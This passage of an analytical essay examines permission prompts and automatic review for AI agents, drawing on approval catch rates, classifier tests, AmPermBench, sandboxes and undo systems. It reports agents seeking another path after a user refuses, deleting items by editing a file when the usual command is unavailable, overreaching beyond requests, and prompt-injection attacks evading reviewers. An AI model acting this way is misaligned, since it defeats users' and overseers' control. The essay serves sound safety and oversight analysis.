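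This first pass ignores likelihood, following Microsoft's advice to rank threats by impact. The firm has little idea how often its bookkeeper is in each state, and a low guess would make it easy to drop the worst outcomes.

The team can also save work within a row by assuming that the bookkeeper approves everything he sees. If the control still prevents the loss, the habituated and rushed states need no separate analysis. The absent and mistaken states still need it, because those losses may occur without a prompt.

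Pruning will sometimes remove a row that mattered. Sempreboni and colleagues examined three of the 2,048 rows for the Danish ticket. Two were already known to be vulnerable, and the third revealed a new attack in which infected phones copied valid tickets and passed them to other travellers. The passenger and the inspector both behaved as they should. A rule that considered one ticket at a time would have dropped that row, because a single free ride is a trivial loss, but a rule that adds up repeated losses might have kept it.

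A team can limit the harm from dropping rows by recording which ones it dropped and why. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022) recommends a modular model that analysts can extend with new human threats, because such systems easily become very complex. The bookkeeper's firm could start with payments and deleted records, then restore a row when an incident, a near miss or a new permission justifies it.

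## How much protection does an approval step add, and how far can the figure be trusted?

A team can list the paths to a loss without knowing how likely each one is, but it needs a number to choose between an approval prompt and another control. A short formula gives one, but several of its inputs are guesses, and the user's behaviour is the hardest to guess.

### What approval saves

The loss that a firm should expect despite an approval step is

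expected loss = D × (1 − c) × H

where D is the number of dangerous actions that reach the user in a year, c is the user's catch rate, and H is the average harm from an action that gets through. Suppose that 20 dangerous actions a year reach the staff who approve an agent's work, and each would cost their company $5,000. Without review, the company loses $100,000. If staff catch half of them, it loses $50,000.

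The catch rate falls as prompts accumulate, so a single value of c can be misleading. Suppose the rate falls in a straight line over 50 prompts from 17% to 5%, the early and late rates among Anthropic's testers, and a dangerous action is equally likely at any point. The catch rate then averages 11%, and approval saves the company $11,000 a year. If engineers cut each session to 25 prompts by removing only prompts for harmless actions, the average rises to 14% and the annual saving rises by $3,000 to $14,000.

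These savings are probably overestimated, because a refusal doesn't always prevent the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. If the agent reached the same harmful result another way after a fifth of refusals, the saving would fall by a fifth. D also leaves out the dangerous actions that a standing rule allows without a prompt, so the company has to add their full cost.

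### When is a prompt worth showing?

A single prompt saves p × c × H on average, where p is the chance that the action is dangerous. It costs the user some time, T. It also makes the user slightly less likely to catch whatever comes later. If each prompt lowers the catch rate for the rest of the session by δ, and the later prompts carry a total expected harm of R (the sum of p × H for each of them), the lost attention costs δ × R. The prompt is therefore worth showing only if

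p × c × H > T + δ × R

Suppose the user's time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and the catch rate is 15%. Suppose also that one in 500 payments to a new supplier is fraudulent and would cost $5,000. A prompt for such a payment then saves $1.50 on average, and the ten seconds the user spends reading it cost 10 cents. The decline among Anthropic's testers, 12 points over 50 prompts, gives a δ of 0.0024. If ten similar payments follow, R, the expected fraud loss across them, is $100, and the lost attention costs 24 cents. The prompt is worth showing because its total cost of 34 cents is less than the $1.50 it saves.

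By contrast, a prompt for opening a file saves less than a cent if one in 100,000 such actions would do the same harm. Even if the user clicks instantly, the prompt costs 24 cents in attention, about 32 times what it saves.

Developers can easily overlook this burden because it falls on somebody else. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) treats every false alarm or unnecessary prompt as a negative externality, a harm to everything else that needs the user's attention, and discusses a tax on attention as one possible remedy. The idea resembles the compliance budget, but it puts the responsibility on whoever uses up the attention. It also means R should include warnings from other programs, which an agent's maker has little reason to count.

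The rule leaves out the work that a user delays by refusing harmless actions. A fuller version would add that to the right-hand side.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the related problem of when an agent should pause during a long task so that the user can check its progress. Their model balances the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, checks scheduled using the model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. Completion time fell by about 29% when the error came early but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

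This works for ordinary errors, but the model accounts only for time and assumes that a check reveals every error. In the team's preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The assumption matters more for dangerous actions. With a perfect catch rate, the payment prompt in the example would appear to save $10 instead of $1.50.

### Does a person add much to automatic review?

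A company could use both kinds of review and let either one stop an action. Anthropic ran its automatic review on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw, and its published counts are enough to fill in this table:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

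Automatic review alone stops 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals raises this to 89.6%, or 943 commands. If the testers' misses were independent of the software's, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that automatic review missed, or about 16, and the combined rate would be 90.5%. They refused only 6, so the commands that got past the software were also harder for people to catch.

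The estimate is based on only six refusals out of 116. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 11%, so the true gain from adding a person could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. That range may be too narrow, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, all six refusals could have come from one of them.

Anthropic also did not run the two reviews as one system, so the testers worked without an automatic review. In a combined product, users would see fewer dangerous commands and would know that software had already checked the ones they saw, and both could make them less careful. But they might also see fewer prompts, which should help. The combined rate could therefore be higher or lower than 89.6%.

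Who makes the final decision matters even more. If the product asked the user to confirm every block and she decided as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both reviewers rejected would stay blocked, and the catch rate would fall from 89.0% to 13.0%. A warning that software had flagged the command as dangerous would presumably make her more cautious, but Yan's participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach that a model referred to them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

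*Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent judgements from a person and an AI over showing the person the AI's advice. But a second judgement helps only if it contains information the first lacks, and testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands supplied little.

At these rates, a person catches one extra dangerous command out of every 176. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, each extra catch requires reviewing about 176,000 commands, which takes 488 hours at ten seconds each. Having someone approve every command is hard to justify unless a dangerous command causes more than about $17,500 of harm on average.

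The calculation may undervalue the user's approval in cases where the agent exceeds its instructions. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automatic review missed 17% of 52 real cases of such overreach but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Users know what they meant, so they could add more protection in these cases than Anthropic's testers did against commands planted by someone else.

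### Better judgement or more refusals?

A catch rate depends on both how well a person recognises danger and how readily they refuse. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion is how suspicious an action must look before the person refuses it.

Imagine that every action gives the user an impression of danger, which can be scored. Harmless actions average 0 and dangerous ones average 1.5, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The user's sensitivity is then 1.5. What she catches depends on where she draws the line:

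| She refuses if the score is above | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 0.6% |

Her ability is the same in every row. To work backwards from results, an analyst uses

d′ = z(share of dangerous actions refused) − z(share of harmless actions refused)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

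For Anthropic's testers, the second share is unknown. If it was also 13.6%, their sensitivity was zero and they were guessing. Their sensitivity was about 0.8 if the share was 3%, and about 1.5 if it was 0.5%. The last figure would mean they could often sense a difference but rarely acted on it. Clearer prompts would help people who can't tell the difference, but people who can tell and still rarely refuse may need fewer harmless prompts, or a way to refuse that doesn't stop their work.

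The same formula helps explain why clearer approval screens worked in Hossain and colleagues' study. Between their conventional prompt and their best screen, refusals rose from 45.0% to 75.8% for unsafe actions and from 8.3% to 14.2% for harmless ones. Sensitivity increased from about 1.3 to 1.8. If sensitivity had stayed the same and people had only become more willing to refuse, they would have refused about 57% of the unsafe actions. By this rough calculation, better judgement accounts for about 18 points of the 31-point gain and greater caution for the rest.

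Software also has a criterion. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast filter that errs towards blocking. The filter caught 93.4% of the real overreach but also stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags, and the full system caught 83% and stopped 0.4%. Judged by catch rate alone, the second stage made the system worse. But sensitivity rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the system became better at telling the two apart and also less inclined to block. (The 52 cases of overreach make these values imprecise.)

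*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high catch rate can hide frequent rejection of correct answers. Five language models checked another model's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The checkers caught nearly all the errors, but one went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully the work had been done.

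### Adjusting for working conditions

A firm that has no test results can try human reliability analysis. One well-known technique is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. The analyst chooses a basic error rate for the type of task and scales it up for each condition that makes errors more likely. Every condition has a maximum multiplier, m, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect, a, applies:

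error rate = basic rate × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

The figures in this example are invented. In good conditions, the bookkeeper who approves an agent's payments misses 2% of wrong payments. Time pressure can multiply his errors by up to 5, and interruptions by up to 3. At month end each has half its full effect, so each factor is halfway between 1 (no effect) and its maximum, which gives 3 for time pressure and 2 for interruptions. His error rate is then 2% × 3 × 2, or 12%. Removing the time pressure would cut the rate to 4%, while removing the interruptions would cut it only to 6%, which suggests fixing the time pressure first.

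HEART is poorly suited to many permission prompts because it works best on tasks that people normally do well. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and multiplying that error rate by more than about 1.2 would push it past 100%. Multiplying the odds instead keeps the rate below 100%. The curve from the field experiment on app permissions uses odds, with each additional warning multiplying the odds of a refusal by about 0.97.

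But even a better formula gives an unreliable figure if its inputs are invented. It would probably be more honest for a firm with no data to rank the conditions without probabilities, as Thron and colleagues do.

### Rare dangers and artificial settings

Measured rates have problems too, and the first is how common dangerous prompts are in experiments. To estimate a catch rate of around 15% to within five percentage points, a team needs about 200 dangerous prompts. Participants would have to answer 400 prompts in total if half were dangerous, but 200,000 if only one in a thousand were.

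*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches for common and rare targets. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. A catch rate from an experiment where dangerous actions are common is therefore probably higher than the rate in everyday use, where they are rare, even if users are just as able to recognise the danger.

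This is difficult to correct for. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and few studies tested targets rarer than 1%. The shift was also larger when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. An agent's users seldom get that feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller.

*Improving Computer Security Dialogs* points out that people take more risks in a laboratory than in daily life, so artificial settings can also make catch rates too low. Since another bias raises them, a firm can't be sure whether a published figure is too high or too low.

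A study inside a real product could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign users to see a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt once in every 20, 200 or 2,000 prompts, and compare how often each group refused it. The rarest condition would need many users. Researchers couldn't test fewer users more often instead, because Becker and colleagues found that planted targets work by making people expect more targets, so frequent tests would raise the catch rate the study was meant to measure.

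### Different users behind one average

Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so their 13.6% catch rate could have two explanations. Every tester could have had a 13.6% chance of refusing any dangerous command, or 13.6% of testers would always refuse and the rest never would. In the first case, a user would have only a 0.3% chance of refusing three attempts in a row, so an attacker who tried three times would almost always get a dangerous command approved. In the second case, 13.6% of users would be safe however often the attacker tried.

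A firm can't safely use a personality test to choose its approvers, because researchers have had little success in predicting who is careful. In *Email fraud*, participants judged whether emails were genuine and were right 68% of the time on average. Sensation seeking and cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning one's first answer) modestly predicted how well people told genuine emails from fake ones, but other personality measures didn't. Desolda and colleagues cite a review of 32 possible predictors of falling for phishing that found no strong one.

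The way one person decides also varies. *Many phish in the 𝒞* criticises signal detection models of phishing for assuming that each person always decides in one fixed way. Someone who compares the details of one payment may approve the next because the supplier's name is familiar. Testing the same users several times over a few months, on busy and quiet days, would show how much of the variation is between people and how much depends on the day.

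### When users, attackers and products adapt

A new safeguard can make users less careful. Zhou and colleagues warn that people who trust an agent too much may check it less or stop checking altogether. Nobody appears to have measured whether users relax when an agent's maker adds a safeguard, but the loss formula shows that this could make the safeguard do more harm than good. Suppose users catch half of all dangerous actions, and a new filter blocks 30% of them before users see them. If users then catch only 20% of the rest, the share getting through rises from 50% to 56% (0.7 × 0.8).

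This risk is much smaller when a strong safeguard comes before weak reviewers. Even if Anthropic's testers had approved every command they saw, automatic review would have let through only 11% of the dangerous ones, while the testers on their own approved 86%. A company could measure the effect by adding a filter for a random half of its users and telling only some of them about it.

Attackers adapt by looking for whatever users miss. In Wauters's game, the most effective threat got past players about twice as often as the average one. An attacker who knew this would use that threat every time, so a team should put the lowest catch rate into the formula for attacks and keep the average for accidents. Defenders can adapt too. After the safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic which attacks had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened its automatic review and the miss rate across Apollo's tests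 fell from 12% to 7%. No comparable exercise exists for users. A red team could repeatedly test consenting users, changing its attack each time, and report how the catch rate falls.

Catch rates can also become outdated as products change. Anthropic reported in one article that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in a later one that they approved 97%. The difference could reflect the users, the agent's behaviour or which actions still trigger a prompt. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic review was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. People who still approve actions by hand are therefore more likely to have chosen to, and they may be more careful than the users measured earlier. A catch rate should come with a date and version number, and the product's maker should repeat a small, fixed test after each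 major release.

### Can a company test its users fairly?

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect, but a reader can't tell from them whether users keep approving actions because they trust the agent or because of the carelessness and time pressure that practitioners described in *Let the Agent Do It?*. To judge whether an approved action was dangerous, someone also has to look at the surrounding work, which may include passwords, private messages or customers' names.

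In Anthropic's analysis of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is some of the best evidence from everyday use, but it covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The company also doesn't say that it assigned permission modes at random, so the groups may have differed in their work as well as their safeguards. Random assignment would address that, though it would be irresponsible to assign anyone to a mode that the company already believes is much more dangerous.

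Planted prompts reveal more but involve deception. Airport screeners know that they will be tested with fictitious weapons. The computer alerts them as soon as they find one, and they have to retrain if their monthly results fall below a standard. An agent's users haven't agreed to anything similar. A company could ask them for permission to run occasional unannounced tests, make sure that approving a fake action does nothing, and keep individual results from their employers. Users who agree may be unusually careful, so the company should also compare their ordinary refusal rates with those of users who decline to be tested.

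It shouldn't present the tests mainly as protection for the user. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people examine each scan.

Small firms can't run experiments like these. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and expensive testing in every setting where people oversee AI. The agent's maker can better afford the testing because it can spread the cost over all its customers. But a rate measured among programmers may not apply to a bookkeeper approving payments, so the maker would have to publish results for each kind of user and action.

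## Which decisions should stay with the user?

People who approve an agent's actions one by one catch few planted dangers, but software can only guess what they wanted done. A permission prompt requires the user to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether she meant it to happen. Much of the disagreement about keeping people involved comes from treating these as one question.

### Five reasons to keep people involved

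Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, that agent security requires people. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products, and sorted the safeguards into five kinds. Limits on what the agent can reach, approval while it works, and rules written in advance each appeared in at least 14 of the products. No product used the other two: labelling data as trusted or untrusted, and intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request.

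They give five reasons why people remain necessary:

1. **Requests are imprecise.** A model that checks an agent's actions against "fix this bug" has a poor standard to check them against.
2. **Some ambiguity is irreducible.** The right action may depend on facts that only the user knows, and a more capable model still can't supply them.
3. **Attackers can target the reviewer too.** Hidden instructions that fool the agent may also fool the model that checks it.
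4. **Stating a wish is more reliable than inferring it.** A rule that confines the agent to one folder works the same way every time, whereas a model has to guess whether opening a password file is part of the job.
5. **The industry has kept people involved.** The makers of 21 products independently chose designs that rely on people, and none trusted a model alone.

Wang and colleagues say that the second and third reasons hold no matter how capable models become. But they call human participation "broken" because every mechanism now in use either burdens users or protects them poorly. They want designers to improve it, as browser makers improved their warnings by simplifying them and showing fewer.

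### The evidence for automatic review

Anthropic took the opposite approach in August 2026, when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code for most plans. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the dispute now affects people like the office manager as well as programmers.

The company bases part of its case on a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those with automatic review and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded each harm's severity from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower with automatic review at every severity level the company tested.

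Automatic review was not yet the default and its users had generally chosen it, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. "Manual approval" also doesn't mean somebody read each command, since many users had standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions its safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the 6.3% that were harmful would be 63 sessions. If they flagged 3,000 sessions with automatic review, perhaps because blocked attempts also raise flags, the 2.4% that were harmful would be 72. Automatic review would then have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions in total. It's equally possible that the systems flagged fewer sessions with automatic review, in which case its benefit is larger than the two rates suggest.

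In Apollo Research's outside tests, which are more controlled, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. Of these, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to Apollo's synthetic attacks and not to ordinary use.

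Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without review, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. The test is better evidence for review in OpenAI's Codex, where the automatic reviewer cut the attack success rate by about two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

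### What happens when the request is ambiguous?

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested automatic review on requests that leave room for error. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four kinds of technical housekeeping. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also runs other people's jobs with similar names. The researchers varied how specific the request was, how many items it might cover and how much was at stake. They ran the prompts in April 2026 on Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

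The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it didn't review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The last row reflects a deliberate choice to let the agent edit files inside the project without review in auto mode, since programmers can normally inspect and reverse such edits. But when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it often got the same effect by editing the file that listed them.

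The middle row is more worrying because the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Retries make the classifier look somewhat worse than it was, because the agent repeated some blocked commands and each repeat was counted again. Still, the agent safely finished only slightly more of the tasks with automatic review (32.8%) than without it (29.7%).

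Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% miss rate with the 17% that Anthropic reported for real overreach. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and everyday requests are rarely that easy to get wrong. They also tested only one model, on invented tasks, four months before auto mode became the default.

In this benchmark, the request and the list of jobs were enough to work out the right answer, so the result doesn't prove that only the user knows what she meant. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls, so it often couldn't tell which jobs belonged to whom. A reviewer with more information might have done much better. By August, Anthropic was giving its classifier some additional information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard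 unsaved work. Repeating AmPermBench on the current version would show how much that helps.

### Which of the five reasons still hold?

The fifth has held up worst. Claude Code's classifier, now the default in a major product, compares each action with what the user asked for, which is very close to intent anchoring. It was in use by April 2026, the cut-off date for Wang and colleagues' survey, so their count of zero either depended on a narrow definition or was already out of date. Popularity was weak evidence anyway, because a company might keep approval prompts either because they work or because they make the user responsible when something goes wrong.

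The third reason is only partly right. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so the text of a poisoned invoice doesn't reach it directly, and an attack on the agent isn't automatically an attack on the classifier. A determined attacker may still get past both. But attackers can also deceive or tire out a person, so this reason doesn't show whether a classifier or a person is the better reviewer.

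The fourth holds for a firm rule about a folder or a spending limit, but not for a click on "allow", which isn't evidence of what the user wants if they haven't read the prompt. Even rules that users write themselves can leave the decision open. In Yan's experiment, most people set theirs to "ask".

The first two reasons still stand and are the strongest. Automatic review can work well when the request states its own limits. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. But if the office manager writes "send the list to the accountant" and her contacts include two accountants, no reviewer, however intelligent, can tell which one she means.

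This is a good argument for asking her which accountant, but not for making her approve forty commands. Wang and colleagues' case therefore supports relying on the user to give instructions more than relying on her to detect attacks. Michael and Roesner similarly agree that users need control and transparency, but want enforcement that depends less on users' responses.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

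A sandbox protects even a user who approves everything, because the agent can't reach files or network addresses outside it. Sandboxing also cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Ji and colleagues. Willison wants to run agents with no access to data or tools that could do harm. After a security researcher reported defeating automatic review, Willison (2026) agreed that anyone at risk of attack also needs a sandbox and restricted network access.

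A sandbox can block work it should allow. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was poorly suited to the task. Some sandboxes were too strict and stopped agents from running tests or building software, while others left valuable files exposed. Of the six coding agents the researchers compared, three left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on, two used it but offered to rerun failed commands outside it, and one had no sandbox.

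That offer gives users a new way to make an unsafe choice. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Codex hit the sandbox's limits and asked to run the command outside it, without showing what the command would do there. A user who wants the job finished will tend to agree, and after enough of these requests may turn the sandbox off permanently.

A sandbox is also less useful for the office manager, since her agent has to reach both her email and the customer list. Limiting who can receive the list would suit her better.

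### Letting the agent act, then undoing mistakes

Another option is to let the agent work freely on changes that it can undo. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. YoloFS still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone.

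The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. The agent let the damage happen in ten tasks without YoloFS, but with it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were held for the user to decide on. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion is easy to spot in projects that small.

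On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also cut permission requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate. That count excludes the final review, which introduces a new risk because someone facing a long list of changes at the end of the day could accept them all with one careless click. In the three cases left to the user, the damage looked like part of the job. In one, a script copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. A program played the user in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would have objected.

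Undo also works only within the system that provides it. It can restore an overwritten invoice but can't recall an email. YoloFS runs only on Linux.

### Approving a plan

A plan lets the user make one decision about the whole task before the agent starts. Users seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than they refuse individual actions. A plan is also a good place to resolve ambiguity. Wang and colleagues propose that software look for unclear points in a request and ask about them at this stage, while the user is still thinking about the task. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask questions about vague programming tasks improved their success by up to 74%. The experiment measured task completion, not safety, but an agent that knows which accountant the manager means is less likely to pick the wrong one.

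Plans take time to read, and the agent may have to depart from them because it learns things as it works. A plan that covered every possibility would be too long for anyone to check. Even a correct approval doesn't guarantee that the action that runs is the one somebody approved, a gap that *Approval Laundering* (2026) calls *approval laundering*.

The user may also approve a vague step and assume she has dealt with the risk. "Tidy up old files" sounds harmless in a plan, but an automatic reviewer might later treat it as consent to a deletion she did not foresee. A plan should therefore list what the agent will leave alone, and software should enforce that list. Explicit limits prevented overreach in Qu and colleagues' test of Claude Code.

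### Predicting what the user would allow

If people's choices are consistent, software could learn them and stop asking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read about tasks such as booking a flight and chose when the assistant could share particular data: always, only this time, not this time or never. The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's choices from their earlier ones and from those of similar people.

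A system that predicted whether participants would grant requests was right 85.1% of the time. When it acted only on predictions it was very confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. It also granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused.

The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out cases where people wanted to decide again next time. About 69% of the remaining answers were "always", so a program that shared everything would have scored the same. The model scored slightly lower, 66.9%, with no record of a person's past choices, and 77.7% with a record of one to four earlier tasks.

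More fundamentally, the model learns what people allow, which can differ from what they need to allow. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat that mistake, and they would no longer see the prompt that gave them a chance to notice it. If the manager approves emails to strangers without reading the addresses, the software will treat her approvals as evidence that she doesn't mind sending them.

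Wu and colleagues expect users to stay involved when predictions of their decisions are less certain, and suggest stricter confidence thresholds for sensitive subjects. The predictions might be safer if they were used to suggest rules that the user can see and correct. Software could also use them only to refuse what the user usually refuses, and ask about everything else.

### Improving the prompts that remain

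Microsoft responded to its red team's findings about approval with advice for designers, who should:

- split compound actions into their parts before asking for approval
- describe each action from the actual tool call and not from the agent's account of it
- require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage
- trigger prompts by fixed rules, so that a model can't decide to skip one
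- monitor how often prompts appear, in case an attacker is trying to tire the user out

The red team's attacks are good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but Microsoft hasn't published a test of whether the remedies help people make better decisions.

Splitting actions into separate approvals would turn ten prompts into forty for a task with ten commands that each do four things. It may also make some attacks harder to see, because Microsoft's red team succeeded with chains of steps that each looked harmless. A better design would show the parts together on one screen and state their combined effect, as the clearest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did.

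Descriptions taken from the tool call prevent the agent from misleading the user, but they can still be unreadable. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations. Their alternative is to ask the user about the effect, for example whether a program may read a particular password file, when the program tries to do it. The user then needs to know why the file matters rather than understand the command, but a program that reads the file for a good reason still looks the same as one that steals it.

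Asking for approval only when an action is hard to reverse is probably the most useful recommendation, because it removes routine prompts and leaves users more attention for the rest. Wang and colleagues describe a research system, RTBAS, that asks users to approve only risky actions. In controlled experiments it stopped all the targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, though no product in their survey had adopted the idea. However, the software may misjudge which actions are reversible. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details is easy to reverse only until the next payment goes out. Users who have learned to expect a prompt before every serious action have little reason to look for one that went ahead without a prompt.

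### Dividing the decisions

Some experienced users already keep certain decisions for themselves. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed people at three companies who use automatic review for most of their work. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, still checks each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer verifies every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured the software not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these interviews to promote the product, so they don't show how typical such habits are. But even these satisfied customers kept control of decisions that affect other people or are hard to reverse. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

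The same reasoning gives the office manager a short list of decisions:

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the task is and what is off limits | The manager, before the agent starts | Nobody else knows what she wants |
| Which accountant should get the list | The manager, by choosing from her contacts | She knows the answer, and choosing takes more thought than clicking "allow" |
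| Whether a command hides an attack | Software | People miss most of these, and she can't read the code |
| Whether the agent may open an ordinary work file | A limit set in advance | The question comes up too often to deserve her attention |
| Whether to keep a batch of edits | The manager, with deletions and overwritten figures at the top | She may recognise damage that looks like part of the job |
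| Whether the list may go to somebody new | The firm | The customers and the firm would bear most of the harm |

The last row shows that the user isn't always the right person to ask. Some choices also shouldn't be open to whoever supplies the agent's files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's own settings can't start a session in bypass mode, so downloading a stranger's code doesn't turn off the prompts.

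Current products make it difficult for users to delegate some decisions and keep others. Michael and Roesner found that Codex's automatic review applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't let it handle files while she kept control of email. They found the opposite problem in ChatGPT's chat mode, where users couldn't approve any action in advance.

A block that the user can overrule with one click protects little, so some blocks should be harder to lift. Claude Code now refuses outright to send secrets or private code to outsiders, and a user who wants to send them anyway has to leave automatic review or run the command herself. These extra steps are a nuisance when the block is wrong, but either is much harder to do by reflex than a single click.
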